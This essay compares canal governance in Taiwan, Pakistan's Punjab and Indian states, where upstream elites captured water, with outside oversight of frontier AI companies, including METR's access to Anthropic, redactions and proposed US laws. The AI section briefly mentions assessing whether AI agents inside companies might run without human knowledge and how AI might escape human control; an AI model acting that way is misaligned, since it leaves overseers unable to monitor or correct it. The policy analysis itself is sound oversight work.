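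The associations lost much of their purpose as farming declined. Many farmers bought electric pumps, and from the early 1980s, hired water guards took over work farmers had once done together. In 1994 the government began paying the farmers' fees, which weakened their sense that the associations belonged to them. Meanwhile, factories wanted more water. The associations controlled about 60 percent of Taiwan's water supply, according to Hioe (2022), and industries had to pay them for a share in dry years. Campaigners also wanted a body with legal powers to stop factories from polluting the canals.

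In October 2020 the government turned all 17 associations into offices of a new national Irrigation Agency. Rich urban associations with valuable land protested most. Many professional staff welcomed civil-service benefits, and most ordinary farmers did not mind as long as they got their water and paid nothing. Farmers' groups survive at the lowest level. *Irrigation Group Operations*, from the Yilan Management Office in the northeast, lists 195 of them. Their leaders help the agency with irrigation and other work.

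When it launched, the new agency mainly aimed to irrigate more land, including 370,000 hectares outside the old associations' territory (Taipei Times, 2020). Within weeks, the government cut off water to 19,000 hectares because of drought. Protesters told the Taipei Times (2020) that farmers no longer had an organisation to negotiate for them. The associations might not have prevented the cut, but in earlier shortages they had bargained with industry over compensation.

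Japan largely kept its self-governing associations. According to the OECD, farmers there still pay around 500 dollars per hectare and must also contribute labour.

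## Did handing canals to farmers' organisations help the tail?

While South Korea and Taiwan were absorbing their irrigation associations into the state, governments in India and Pakistan were trying the opposite. From the 1990s they set up farmer organisations (also known as water users' associations), elected bodies of irrigators that take over some of the Irrigation Department's tasks. Supporters expected farmers to watch and maintain their own canals better than officials had. But governments designed these bodies and gave them canals that officials had run for decades, whereas the old user-run canals of Nepal had grown out of farmers' own efforts.

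Two studies of whether farmers far from the source got more water reached opposite results. *Decentralizing corruption* (Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima, 2021) found that theft increased on the channels that farmer organisations took over in Pakistan's Punjab. Das and Dutta found that elected water councils in Orissa brought more water to distant plots.

### More theft on Punjab's channels

Punjab's assembly passed its reform law in 1997, with strong encouragement from the World Bank, but farmers did not take over their first distributary until 2005. *The impact of water users associations on the productivity of irrigated agriculture* calls the reform half-hearted and describes who opposed it. Some opponents had been profiting by making water artificially scarce and unpredictable. Others were influential landowners who wanted as much water as they could get. They portrayed the reform as a privatisation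 that foreign lenders were forcing on Pakistan. Small farmers and tenants were also worried, because they expected higher water fees and exploitation by influential farmers.

The new organisations monitored the rotation of water along their channels, mediated disputes and collected the fees that paid for operation and maintenance. According to Dawn's account of the research, 394 organisations ran 1,007 of the 2,860 channels studied, and the department kept the other 1,853.

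Because of that division, Jacoby and colleagues could compare the two groups, using the same daily gauge records as the lobbying study, from 2006 to 2014. The government might have chosen unusual areas for the reform, so they compared how much each group changed over time. Suppose the tail's delivery performance ratio was 92 percent of the head's before a handover and 85 percent afterwards, while on channels that stayed with the department it fell from 92 to 90. A dry river could have caused a 2-point fall in both groups, so the researchers would attribute only the other 5 points to the handover.

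Brookings' *The elusive promise of local governance*, written by one of the researchers, describes two versions of this comparison. One compared channels where farmers organised early with channels where they organised late. The other matched reformed channels with nearby ones in adjacent administrative zones where the reform had not yet started. Neighbouring channels have similar weather and soil, so the matching rules out many other explanations.

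Upstream theft increased enough to raise the value of land at the head by 9 percent. On channels the department still ran, head land was worth about 11 percent more than tail land. A 9 percent rise would increase that premium to about 21 percent, even if tail land lost no value. Total farm income also fell, so farmers at the head gained less than farmers at the tail lost.

Theft increased most where the larger landowners were upstream. Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima (2018), in *Decentralization and redistribution*, explain this with a version of the lobbying model. Before the handover, tail-enders had complained to the local official's superiors, who might have no particular tie to the channel. Afterwards, they had to persuade an organisation of their neighbours, in which the big upstream families could have more influence. Researchers call this elite capture, meaning that powerful local people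 come to run an elected body for their own benefit.

The gauge readings don't identify who took the water, though, and they would have looked similar if an organisation had merely let silt build up. They could also exaggerate the harm. If the handover stopped corrupt staff from overstating the flow at the tail, the recorded flow would have dropped even if the real flow had not, and it would have dropped most where upstream landowners had paid the most in bribes. Staff who resented losing their canals also had reason to under-report the flow to make the farmers look bad. There is no sign that either kind of misreporting affected the records on a large scale.

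### Elected water councils in Orissa

Orissa's government began setting up farmers' bodies in 1994, with little success, and gave them legal standing in 2002. Each body, called a Pani Panchayat (water council), covers 300 to 600 hectares and about 15 outlets. The farmers at each outlet elect three members for six years, one each from the upper, middle and lower reaches. The three take turns representing the outlet on the council's executive committee. Councils clear silt and weeds, build field channels and encourage farmers to share water fairly. The irrigation department still decides when to release water into the canal.

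Das and Dutta picked 80 councils at random in eight districts and analysed answers from 1,411 farmers. Every area had a council by the time of the survey in 2019, so there was no group without one. They therefore relied on differences in how many terms each council had served, counting the current one, and on how that number had changed in ten years. Leaving out the controls, their equation was

*W* = *a* + *γT* + *λd* + *δTd*

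where *W* is the number of water releases that reached a plot in the season, *T* is the number of council terms and *d* is the plot's distance from the canal in hundreds of metres. The estimate of *λ* was −0.163. A plot one kilometre away (*d* = 10) therefore got about 1.6 fewer releases than a plot beside the canal if there had never been a council. The average ten years earlier was about 7.

The estimate of *δ* was 0.089, so each term narrowed the gap by about 0.9 releases at one kilometre. The paper's text gives 0.09, but that is the figure for 100 metres. At one kilometre, one term closes more than half of the gap and two close all of it. A third would put the distant plot a full release ahead of the near one, which is a reason not to extend the straight line too far. Few farmers were a kilometre from the canal. The average plot was 355 metres away, where the original shortfall was about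 0.6 of a release.

The councils seem to have helped mainly by giving distant farmers somebody to complain to. About four-fifths of all farmers spoke to a council member at least once a season, and everyone more than 1,500 metres from the canal did. When Das and Dutta compared each farmer's present and past supply, they found that the gap between near and distant farmers had narrowed mostly among those in regular contact with a council member. They found no clear evidence that councils with more terms spent more on their canals. Contact may partly be a result of good service, since farmers stop talking to a representative who never helps.

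### How much of the Orissa result rests on memory?

Random mistakes in what farmers remembered from ten years before would only make the results less precise. But if distant farmers who liked their council remembered conditions back then as worse than they were, that would produce the pattern Das and Dutta found.

Das and Dutta also ran a comparison that needed no long recall, using only the releases farmers reported for the latest season. The estimated narrowing was about 0.2 releases per kilometre for each term, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They trust the ten-year comparison more, because councils with more terms may differ from the others in ways the survey missed. That is reasonable, but it means the main finding depends on farmers' memory.

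Oddly, plots right beside the canal also gained about three releases with each council term. The department controls the releases, so a council could not have produced the extra ones by policing its members. Perhaps councils pressed the department for more water, or perhaps areas that held more elections had better supplies for other reasons. Either way, some of the extra water would have reached distant plots without anyone near the canal taking less. The survey also counted releases, not volumes, so a trickle that reached the plot for a day could count the same as a week of full flow.

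The estimates for income are harder to believe. Without a council, a plot a kilometre from the canal was estimated to earn 38,000 rupees less than one beside it, although average revenue ten years earlier was only about 22,000. Council terms had no effect on the amount of rice, so the whole effect on income came through its price. Das and Dutta suggest that a poor water supply lowers the quality of the grain, which may be right, but the estimated effect still looks too large.

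They also report that distant farmers bought more land as councils became established. The area these farmers bought did increase, but their chance of buying any land in a given year hardly changed. Farmers near the canal became less likely to buy, which accounts for most of the difference between the two groups.

Das and Dutta published a revised version in November 2025 with the same main conclusions. Their survey is some evidence that the councils helped distant plots, but much weaker evidence than the flow records from Punjab.

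### Could both results be right?

The two studies measured different kinds of inequality. The Punjab gauges show how water is divided between the two ends of a channel, but not how farmers share it below an outlet. The Orissa survey measures a plot's distance from the main canal by adding the distance from plot to outlet and from outlet to canal. This partly distinguishes the head of a short side channel from its tail, but a plot beside the main canal counts as near even if it is at the canal's far end.

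An invented example shows how a reform could narrow one gap and widen the other. The figures are releases received in a season:

| Plot | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Head outlet, near the canal | 10 | 10 |
| Head outlet, far from the canal | 6 | 9 |
| Tail outlet, near the canal | 8 | 5 |
| Tail outlet, far from the canal | 4 | 4 |

The average gap between near and far plots on the same outlet falls from 4 releases to 1, so a survey like the one in Orissa would find that the reform worked. But anyone reading gauges like those in Punjab would conclude that it failed, because the average gap between the head outlet and the tail outlet rises from 2 to 5. Farmers at the head outlet have learned to share with each other, but they are sharing water that would otherwise have gone to the tail.

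Nobody has measured both gaps in the same place, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the two reforms.

Unequal landholding, an obvious candidate explanation, worked in opposite directions. In Orissa the councils made a difference only where land was more unequal than usual. There, distant plots had been about 2 releases short for each kilometre of distance, and each council term recovered about 1.1 of those. Where land was more equal, distant plots had hardly any shortfall to begin with.

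Land inequality was also much milder in Orissa than on the Punjab channels. The average Orissa farmer had about 2.8 acres and the average council member 4.9, which is hardly enough to intimidate the neighbours. On the Punjab channels, the 2 percent of families with the most land had more than 46 acres.

The location of the large farms may matter more. Das and Dutta checked whether farm size was related to distance from the canal, and found larger gains where it was. But they ignored the direction of the relationship, so their group includes both places where the larger farms were close to the canal and places where they were far from it. They could test the Punjab finding simply by splitting this group, using data they already have.

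The Punjab organisations were also much larger. If their channels were of average size for the province, each organisation had about 50 outlets and 7,500 hectares, more than ten times the area of an Orissa council. Farmers at the two ends of 500 hectares may well know each other, and can walk over to see what the others are doing. But each study covers only one kind of organisation, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of size from that of the other differences.

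The same is true of Orissa's reserved seats, because every council had them. The rule also gave distant farmers less power than it appears to. The lower reaches were represented at every outlet, but the executive committee made the council's decisions. Of the committee members Das and Dutta interviewed, 43 percent came from the upper reaches and 22 percent from the lower ones.

The Punjab researchers would go further and give tail-enders exclusive control of the farmer organisations. Tail-enders would have the strongest reason to stop theft upstream, and farmers at the head would no longer gain from lobbying the organisation. But a big landowner who can intimidate an official can probably intimidate a committee of smaller farmers, and would have little reason to pay it fees. Nobody seems to have tried the idea on these canals. It might work best where some large landowners already have land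 at the tail.

Control of the main supply is a less convincing explanation, because farmers in both places depended on someone else for their water. In Orissa the department kept control of the main supply, and in Punjab the organisations in the study ran only distributaries and smaller channels.

The age of the organisations may also have mattered. In Orissa, councils that had served more terms had members whose landholdings were closer to those of ordinary farmers. Perhaps the richest families dominate the first election and later lose interest or support. The Punjab records stop nine years after the first handover, before most organisations could have gone through a similar change.

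Evidence from elsewhere in Pakistan is mixed. *Mapping Impact of Farmer's Organisation on the Equity of Water and Land Productivity* (Arfan, 2022) used satellite data and a survey to compare canals with and without the reforms. The reformed area in Sindh, the province downstream of Punjab, was fairer on many measures, though considerable inequality remained. If that area was fairer to begin with, the comparison overstates the reform's effect. In a policy brief on the wider Indus system, Arfan concluded that participation had not overcome the unequal supply of canal water. Where landholding was more unequal, management was worse and participation in the associations was lower.

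The Punjab study is the better guide to the effect on farmers at the end of a distributary, because it measured the flow they depend on along the channel and did not rely on anyone's memory. The risk it found is greatest where a few large families own the land upstream.

### Andhra Pradesh and the Indian reforms

Andhra Pradesh, where Wade probably did his fieldwork, passed an association law in 1997 and was one of the first two Indian states to do so, along with Goa. Under such laws, an association typically covers one or two villages, a committee for each distributary coordinates the associations, and a project committee sits above these (Krakowski and Mazur, 2025, *United on Divisive Waters*).

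Krakowski and Mazur cite research by Raju, Dayal and Chatterji (2008), which found that the water supply in Andhra Pradesh became better and fairer after the reform, and that villages at the tail benefited. Head-enders shared the water more fairly because they needed the tail-enders' help with maintenance, as in Nepal.

The tail may also have gained simply because the associations cleared blocked channels, which had helped so much by itself on the state's Sriramsagar canals. Clearing a neglected channel helps the tail without requiring anyone to give up water, so it is the easiest success an association can have, but the benefit lasts only until the silt returns. A fairer division of the water is harder to achieve and would be better evidence that the reform had changed how farmers behaved.

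Only landowners elect the associations' governing bodies, so tenants and labourers have no vote. Women gained some leading positions in Andhra Pradesh, according to the same research, but that is weak evidence of whether wealthy upstream families dominated the associations. The most encouraging evidence Krakowski and Mazur cite is Bhatt's 2013 study of Gujarat, which found no capture. Some of Gujarat's associations started with training and support from charities, and early ones often worked informally until they had proved themselves. Results from associations that farmers chose to join are a poor guide to how associations work when a state sets them up everywhere by law.

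Krakowski and Mazur's own results are about conflict. They compared states that passed association laws at different times and found that riots fell by a third within three years and by nearly two-thirds after a decade. Villagers also reported fewer conflicts, more cooperation over water and better access to irrigation. The results are impressive, but they do not show how farmers at the two ends of a canal fared, and a village with little conflict may still be unfair, as on the Tungabhadra canal.

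Krakowski and Mazur think the reforms worked because they transferred administrative, political and financial powers together. They contrast this with Indian health services, where a transfer that left out control of the money led to higher child mortality. But transferring more powers does not protect farmers at the tail if the people who receive them farm at the head. Punjab's farmer organisations were elected, managed their channels and collected the fees, and theft still rose.

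In *Different Asias, Same Problems* (2016), Nickum and Mollinga reviewed decades of farmers' associations in India and China and judged the results "mixed, to say the least". They even question whether management by users makes sense on large canals that serve many small farmers. In China's Hubei province, associations improved the service and reduced conflicts, and farmers became more willing to pay. But another arm of government set the water price and kept it too low to cover the canals' maintenance.

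### India keeps its associations and Punjab takes its canals back

Sixteen Indian states had laws on farmers' associations by September 2025, according to Krakowski and Mazur. Maharashtra's 2005 law is unusually strict because it requires officials to distribute irrigation water only through associations. The national government has favoured involving farmers in canal management since its 1987 water policy, but each state decides for itself.

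Passing a law does not guarantee working associations, and Orissa's first attempt produced few. By 2014 the state counted about 25,000 councils, far too many for anyone to check closely. The councils also don't give farmers at the end of the canal an independent record of the flow. Without meters on the canals, neither the state nor the farmers can tell whether a council is working.

Pakistan's Punjab abandoned its reform in May 2019, when, as Dawn reported, the provincial governor signed an ordinance abolishing the authority that had overseen it. The farmer organisations became inactive, the irrigation department's engineers took back the canals, and the revenue department took over fee collection. An official justified the change by saying that farmers had paid only 45 percent of their water fees in the authority's areas, compared with 70 percent where the irrigation department ran the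 canals.

That argument is weak as it stands because the areas may have differed before the reform. It also treats unpaid fees as the problem, but they may have been a symptom, since farmers who got less water after the handover had good reason to stop paying. If Jacoby and colleagues are right, the reversal may have helped the tail, but only by returning it to the shortages it had before the reform. Gauge records from after 2019 could show whether it did.

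The same ordinance also created the *khal panchayat*, a council for the farmers who share a single outlet. Organising farmers by outlet was sensible, but it gave them no control over theft along the distributary. The councils had little support. The authority in charge of them had 197 posts, 50 of them vacant, in a province with some 58,000 outlets.

The government then decided to close that authority too. In *The Punjab Khal Panchayat (Repeal) Bill 2025* (2025), it told the Provincial Assembly of the Punjab that the authority had failed in its duties, spent more than it could afford and faced constant lawsuits. The authority's liabilities had reached 412 million rupees. The assembly passed the bill on 10 March 2025, three weeks after its introduction. The authority's property and many of its staff went to the Irrigation Department.

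The department now runs the canals under *The Punjab Irrigation, Drainage and Rivers Act 2023*, which replaced a colonial law of 1873. The Act makes canal officers responsible for giving irrigators their authorised shares, under the control of the department's top civil servant. It also provides for rewards for informants, a register of officers' interests, and canal patrols with powers of arrest. Farmers can appeal against certain orders, but the Act bars the civil courts from matters within the officers' jurisdiction. A farmer at the tail with a complaint about the officers therefore has few places to take it outside the officers' own system.

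The Act also provides for minimum standards of service and independent measurement of whether the canals meet them. Officers may install water gauges on private land with the owner's consent or after fifteen days' notice, and can act at once to detect unauthorised use. Automatic gauges with published readings would do more for the tail than another change of management, because they would give tail-enders the evidence that those in Chishtian lacked. New gauges will not help them much if the department's staff take the readings and do not publish them.

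## How much do outside overseers of leading AI firms depend on those firms?

Outside overseers of AI companies usually have to ask for access to evidence, whereas farmers could read a public gauge without permission. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, hold most of the evidence about what those systems can do and how their staff use them before release. To get it, an overseer needs either the company's consent or a law that compels the company to hand it over. At the end of 2026, a few government bodies can use such a law, but government testing institutes and private evaluators rely almost entirely on consent.

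### What the law can compel

The European Union has the strongest oversight powers now in force. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can test a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may struggle to see what a company does with a model it keeps in-house.

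California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers. But each company writes its own framework, and the law gives officials no power to test a model themselves. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

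The US Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that allows companies to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes this as sticking to self-regulation.

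The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The president, but not the companies, can dismiss Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who chairs the government task force that agreed the dates.

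No UK law requires companies to submit frontier models for testing, and the country's AI Security Institute tests them by agreement. A Foreign Office minister said in a written answer on 3 December that the institute "maintains strong relationships" with developers and continues to test the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). In September, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had planned to ask companies whether such testing should be compulsory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

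The table compares the Commission's AI Office and the British institute with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models:

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The law compels it for models on the EU market | Companies agree to it | Companies agree to it |
| Money | EU budget | UK government | Mainly donations, with free use of companies' models |
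| Who can remove its head | European Commission | UK government | Its own board |
| Staff | More than 125 in 2025, only some of them on frontier models | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time people on its largest assessment of Anthropic |

No AI company can sack the head of any of these bodies, but a company that dislikes the findings of the British institute or METR can refuse them access next time. Governments also rely on METR's expertise. METR lists the British institute as a partner and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, so some of what those two bodies know probably comes indirectly from access that companies chose to give.

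### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let METR see more than any other outside evaluator is known to have seen at a leading AI company. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build better models, their abilities may grow faster than anyone can check them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of a model, and METR used most of them for data analysis.

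*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which included training metrics, computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

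Mowshowitz points out that an earlier estimate of the speed-up was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. But METR was still using Anthropic's index, which the company had adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR could not say whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

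METR also checked Anthropic's public report on the risks of its models, published in August, against a longer private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

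METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had let it see its files, and it had no power to make the company act on the criticism.

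### Most of the best evidence stayed private

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company used this right to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

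Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company refused a UK House of Commons committee's request for the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated the reason on the company's behalf, called the material highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

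The reason is plausible, because details of how one company trains its models faster would help others do the same, and a faster race could be more dangerous. But the same details are also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, so an outsider cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest led to a particular cut.

It is less obvious why a parliamentary committee could not read the report in private. Byrne, the committee's chair, made this point in a reply on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), and asked for a confidential copy within a week. Byrne also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. A confidential copy could leak, but Anthropic had already accepted some risk of a leak when it gave METR access.

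There is no sign that Anthropic used the redactions to hide an unwelcome conclusion. METR published its estimate of the speed-up and its criticism of the August report. But readers have to trust METR on how the redacted evidence supports them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that the science of how AI might escape human control is too young for the usual kind of audit. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, and companies do not make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly check. If only evaluators see the evidence, other researchers cannot help develop better methods.

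### How independent is the evaluator?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

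In early 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge. It stood by its conclusions, but said that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected both the design of the assessment and smaller decisions along the way. The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could have withdrawn, without the public learning of it, at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings.

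Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings on the speed-up. Those findings, and an earlier review, weaken the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its own conclusion, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to change the public version. Three months after that review, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

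At least one company, Anthropic, has tolerated criticism from an evaluator, METR, that it could have shut out. Doing so after a harsh review would have looked bad, which gives METR some protection. But METR and Anthropic agreed each time on the most important point, that the models were not yet very dangerous. Nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that it should stop training a model. The objections about staffing and authority also still apply, and half a person-year is very little time for examining a large AI company.

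Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have had a commercial partnership since 2025, so Accenture has business to protect. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor and is therefore free to choose a lenient one.

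### Evaluators whom companies could not send home

Three proposals in Congress would make oversight compulsory. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
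|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Rules on release | Models must meet government safety standards | Government must approve each release of an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

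The SAFE AI Act would do most to reduce dependence on the companies. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, so they would see the kind of evidence that METR could see only by invitation. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given the pace of AI progress.

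The other two bills would leave testing to private organisations, whose independence would depend heavily on who chooses and pays them. A verifier that needs a developer's repeat business has reason to be lenient, even if the law requires the audit. Government evaluators would not have that problem, but they would answer to a Commerce Secretary who may also want the companies to invest and grow.

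The FRONTIER Act has changed since Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. The original would have set national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies already act as if they need the government's consent, whatever the June order said. Such informal pressure can work quickly, but it lets officials treat one company more gently than another without explaining why.

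### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants to keep people involved as AI takes over more of the research, but he opposes a general pause.

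David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. One familiar way this happens is that established companies ask for rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

A company may support a rule because it makes AI safer, because it hampers competitors, or for both reasons, so Amodei's support is not enough to show his motive. Which companies the rules would cover and what compliance would cost would be better evidence. Rules that applied only to the few companies with the strongest models would mostly restrain Anthropic and its largest rivals. If the rules also covered companies trying to catch up, Sacks would have a better case that they were meant to hamper competitors. Another warning sign would be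 letting the companies choose their evaluators.

Critics have also accused Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Amodei's November plan is stronger on this point, since it would let the government block training as well as release.

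### What researchers know about industry influence

Anthropic's draft is a documented attempt to influence Congress, and a normal kind of lobbying. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act both appeared after the leak and are stronger than any earlier federal bill, so the draft evidently did not persuade everyone.

Most research describes how companies try to shape policy but does not measure how far they succeed. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned company influence on academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense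 of others. Their answers are informed opinion from before the current wave of bills, and they do not show that a company changed a particular rule.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that AI companies could attend special workshops with the experts drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while civil society groups had less access. Better access gave the companies more opportunity to influence the text, but it does not prove that they changed it.

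People also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI safety institute, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well, so an overseer that refused to hire former company employees would struggle to find qualified staff. Someone who hopes to work for a company later may be reluctant to offend it, but none of these moves is evidence that anyone softened a finding.

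Britain's House of Commons science committee has objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, after taking a job with Anthropic. Clifford is a former AI adviser to the prime minister. In a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, described the new job as a global lobbying role and called the combination a clear conflict of interest. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two roles. ARIA does not regulate AI companies, and Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of misusing either position. None of the research or reporting described here shows an AI company bribing an overseer.

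## Which findings from the canals carry over to AI regulators?

The conditions that made corruption profitable on canals can also distort the decisions of a regulator who never takes a bribe. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of corrupt canal departments with AI regulators, so the analogy can suggest where to look for problems but is not evidence about AI.

The most closely related work applies Elinor Ostrom's principles for lasting self-governed resources, which she drew partly from irrigation systems. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses them to classify data, computing power and models that a community holds in common. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats the same principles as ways to stop competition within a group from destroying cooperation. Neither discusses officials who sell favours. One of Ostrom's principles is that most people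 affected by the rules can help change them. Garrido-Merchán thinks this separates a commons from a company, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, whose rules come from statute. The success of user-run canals in Nepal is therefore a poor guide to governing a company or running a regulator.

### What matches and what doesn't

| On the canals | With AI regulators | How good is the match? |
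|---|---|---|
| Engineers controlled the gates and sold water | Officials can delay, restrict or approve models | Power documented, sale of favours absent |
| Officials hid flows and outlet sizes from farmers | Companies hold the evidence that officials need | Control of evidence documented, hiding it for gain plausible |
| Ministers sold engineers' postings | Politicians appoint some regulators and take money from the industry | Sale of posts absent, political pressure plausible |
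| A few outlets gained a lot and many lost a little | A few companies gain from weak rules and the public bears the risk | Plausible, but nobody has measured the losses |
| Tail-enders had little influence | People at risk have less access than companies | Partly documented |

Officials' discretion can be worth a great deal to an AI company. Suppose a two-month delay to a new model would cost its developer 500 million dollars. If the chance of on-time approval falls from 100 to 80 percent, a guarantee of on-time approval is worth up to 100 million. The same calculation applies to a farmer who hears that the reservoir is low. Companies release new models several times a year, so, like the farmer, they have to keep going back to officials.

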